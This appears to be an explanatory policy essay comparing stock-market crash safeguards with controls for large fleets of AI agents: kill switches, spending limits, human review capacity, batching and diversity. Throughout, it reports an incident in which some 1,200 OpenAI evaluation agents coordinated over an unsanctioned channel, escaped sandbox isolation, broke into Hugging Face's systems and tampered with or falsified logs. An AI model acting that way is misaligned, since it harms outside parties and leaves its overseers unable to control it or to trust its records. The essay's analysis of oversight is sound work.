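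The behavior of the 700 agents can't be generalized to agents everywhere, because all of them worked for one company, on one evaluation, in a field where breaking into systems is part of the task. The incident shows that a large group of agents can coordinate without permission, but it gives no estimate of how often groups with other tasks would do so. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that recent incidents have further shown how hard it is to control both single agents and the dynamics among many.

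### More actions than people can check

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said that agents bring new risks mainly because of "the ability for something to be done at pace", according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). For agents built on language models, that pace is usually slower than a trading program's, because they often take several seconds to read their input and decide what to do. A person watching one agent could follow its work and interrupt it.

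Suppose 1,200 agents each take an action every ten seconds, for a total of 120 actions a second. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to approve an action, the operator needs 3,600 reviewers on duty at all times. This is why Breeden thinks relying on a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic.

If an automatic filter lets routine actions through and refers one in a thousand to a person, four reviewers are enough. The review then works only if the filter refers the right actions. A filter that refers too many can be as useless as one that refers too few, because reviewers may dismiss the referrals, as Citigroup's trader did when clicking past hundreds of warnings.

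If an operator needs five minutes to decide on a shutdown and carry it out, the 1,200 agents take another 36,000 actions in the meantime. Knight Capital's staff took 45 minutes to stop one program. A sub-second crash leaves no time for a human decision, but with slower agents, stopping them in one minute instead of five prevents four-fifths of those actions. Training staff and giving them clear authority to stop the agents would do more good here than on an exchange.

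### Where the comparison with an exchange breaks down

All programs that trade a stock receive nearly the same price, and every trade can change it, so one firm's trades can affect firms it has never had contact with. Agents that book travel or write software have no such common signal, so a mistake by one is less likely to reach all of them within seconds. They can still be connected through search rankings, shared files or the same underlying model, but these connections tend to be slower and to link only some of the agents.

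The lack of a price also removes a source of stability. When a share falls from $50 to $40 for no reason, anyone who notices can profit by buying it, but when a false claim spreads from agent to agent, nobody automatically gains by correcting it. A group of agents without a price might start fewer cascades than a market but take longer to recover from one.

**Who can stop the agents.** In 2010, one exchange could pause E-mini trading for everyone, while the US stock exchanges had to agree on a common rule for shares. OpenAI had the same kind of control as the futures exchange in the July incident, because it ran all the agents and could switch them off. Nobody has that control when agents from many companies interact, and stopping them is even harder when they use open models, which people can run on their own computers. Breeden says that these models may be only four to eight months behind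 the most advanced closed models and that users can get around their safeguards.

The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash of 6 May 2010. Some actions by AI agents can also be reversed, since an airline can cancel a booking and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment. But nobody can undo the disclosure once a recipient has read a confidential email. When actions are irreversible, a safeguard that takes effect after the first hundred is much less useful, so more of the protection has to come beforehand.

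A broker's program can check an order against a limit in microseconds, because an order consists of little more than a security, a price, a number of shares and whether to buy or sell. An AI agent might instead send a letter or run a program it has just written. The harm depends on the content and on who receives it, so a check may need another language model to read it, which takes longer and will sometimes give the wrong answer.

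Agents leave messages and written reasoning, while researchers who study crashes often don't know who traded. But an exchange's record of trades is more trustworthy, mainly because the exchange keeps it and traders can't alter it. The agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. AI companies could copy exchanges by storing logs where agents can't write to them.

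Investigators also need a right to see the records. The regulators who studied the 2010 crash could identify individual accounts. METR and Redwood's investigators worked unpaid on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could make redactions. According to the report's opening, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One commenter on the report still objected to the terms and called for access like that of the US transport safety board. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and give independent researchers access to the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

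The last difference is who bears the losses. Knight Capital and Citigroup lost their own money when their controls failed, so trading firms have their own financial reasons to install limits. Agents own nothing, and their failures may harm people other than those who run them. Hugging Face, for example, did not run the agents that broke into its systems. In finance, existing rules partly address this problem, since the FCA can hold senior managers responsible for what their firms' agents do. But the FPC still considers it unsettled who is liable and who compensates customers when an automated transaction goes wrong.

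### What each safeguard would need

Bank officials have already proposed carrying some market safeguards over to AI agents. Breeden raised the idea of guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches that could stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch in September, according to Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. The conditions for success differ from one safeguard to another:

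| Safeguard | What it would need | Where it seems most practical |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for all agents | A measurable trigger and authority over everyone involved | One company's agents, or agents trading on an exchange |
| Limits on actions | A unit of harm, added up across all of an operator's agents | Purchases, payments and trades |
| Kill switch | Controls outside the agents' reach, and a plan for unfinished work | Agents on the operator's own computers |
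| Batching | Requests that can wait and that someone can compare | Bookings, quotes and auctions |
| Diversity | Different decision rules, information and update dates | Agents that manage money or deposits |

A trading halt begins when a price reaches a threshold that everyone knows in advance. An operator of AI agents has to choose another measure, such as total spending or the number of requests to one website, but legitimate work can raise either. In the July incident, a much clearer trigger was available, since a single message between agents that are supposed to be isolated is reason enough to pause them and investigate.

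A halt also has to cover the right agents. The trading firms that paused their own systems in 2010 removed buyers but not sellers. Similarly, in computer security, an alarm that stopped the agents that repair software but left attackers' agents running would help the attackers.

Limits are the easiest market safeguard to apply to AI agents, as long as the operator adds up what all the agents do. Knight Capital lacked a limit on its combined activity. Suppose a company lets each of its 1,200 purchasing agents spend up to $100 a day. No single agent can do much damage, but together they can spend $120,000 on the same mistake. A company-wide limit of $20,000 would stop them at a sixth of that.

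For actions without a price, a company could limit the number of emails agents send or files they delete. These limits are crude, since one email can do more harm than ten thousand others. But they can work without anyone understanding the agents' intentions, and they set some upper bound on the damage.

A kill switch must work even if the agents interfere with the system it belongs to, which is a concern given the attempts to alter logs. Operators also need a plan for the tasks it interrupts. A market can close for 15 minutes without much harm because most people can trade later. But if an agent is stopped after paying for one flight and before booking the connecting one, the customer has a ticket for only part of the journey.

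The problem is more serious if a bank depends on its agents to process payments. Breeden, discussing cyberattacks, asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as under a programme Ukraine launched in 2022. A kill switch for important agents would raise the same question. Without a fallback, staff will hesitate to use the switch, giving the agents more time to act.

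Batching suits buyers' assistants, which could wait for several offers before choosing one. Batching would have done little about the break-in, because the agents involved were cooperating and gained nothing from arriving first.

Diversity is hard to achieve when a few companies supply most of the models. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe work on this dependence and note that firms may know little about a model's design or when its supplier will update it. If 500 firms have agents that use the same model and the supplier updates it overnight, all of those agents may react to bad news differently than they did the day before, although none of the firms has changed anything. Kohli's result suggests that the firms should vary their selling rules first. Suppliers could help by releasing updates in stages, so that a fault appears in 5% of agents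 before it reaches the rest.

Using different models would not prevent every crowded trade. The Bank's November report notes that many hedge funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, and that their selling seems to have contributed to a rise in French yields. The funds' shared strategies and borrowing are enough to explain that. AI agents with the same goals and risk limits could also crowd into the same trades, whichever company trained them.

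### Proposals for larger populations of agents

Official guidance so far deals mostly with single firms. The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption include management oversight, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter. These practices can catch a faulty agent but are less suited to a crash in which every agent works as intended. *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA, predicts that risks will shift from harm within one firm towards system-wide harm as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them.

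*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that can lead to them. These include destabilizing dynamics, such as the feedback seen in a flash crash, and network effects, such as the failure of many similar agents at once. The paper recommends testing agents in groups, making their interactions more secure, and developing methods to stabilize networks of agents.

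Testing agents in groups is the right response to the market evidence, because tests of one firm's algorithms can't show how they interact with another firm's. The Bank of England is already trying this with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank in Project Logos, which uses AI agents as portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out which design features cause herding.

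But a simulation contains only the connections its designers put in. The message board at OpenAI was unsanctioned, so a group test based on the planned setup would have kept the agents apart and found nothing. Similarly, a simulated market without delayed prices would have missed part of what went wrong on 6 May 2010. Testers could partly compensate by adding channels that the planned setup lacks, though they would have to guess which ones matter. They would also need access to rival companies' agents, which those companies may want to keep secret.

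*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a "sandbox economy" in which AI agents deal with one another, and discusses how easily events there should be able to affect the human economy. An open sandbox would be more useful than a nearly sealed one, but more of the damage from its crashes would spread to the human economy. The researchers expect an open one to develop by default.

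The separation would work somewhat like a price band, but would limit how much money can cross in a given time. If agents can move at most $1 million an hour between their economy and ordinary bank accounts, a crash among them can't drain money faster than that, which gives people time to meet. The hard part is keeping every other route closed. OpenAI's sandboxes, a technical form of separation run by one expert company, did not keep 1,200 agents apart. An economic boundary between thousands of companies that all profit from crossing it would probably let more through.

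Tomašev and colleagues also propose giving agents verifiable identities and holding auctions in which each user's agent starts with the same budget. Identities would not prevent a chain of events like a crash, but they would let investigators tell whether one operator or 20 had started it. Not knowing this has held back research on crashes for over a decade. The Paris market makers had signed agreements with the exchange, so it knew who they were, and they still sold into falling prices.

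The auctions would make agents more like traders, which would make them easier to control but could also expose them to crashes. A common currency would let an operator set a meaningful limit on total spending, and a central auctioneer could halt all the agents at once. The bids would leave a record that agents can't edit. But all the agents would watch the same prices. If the price of computing time doubled, a thousand agents with the same budget rule might drop out in the same round, and the price would collapse in the next.
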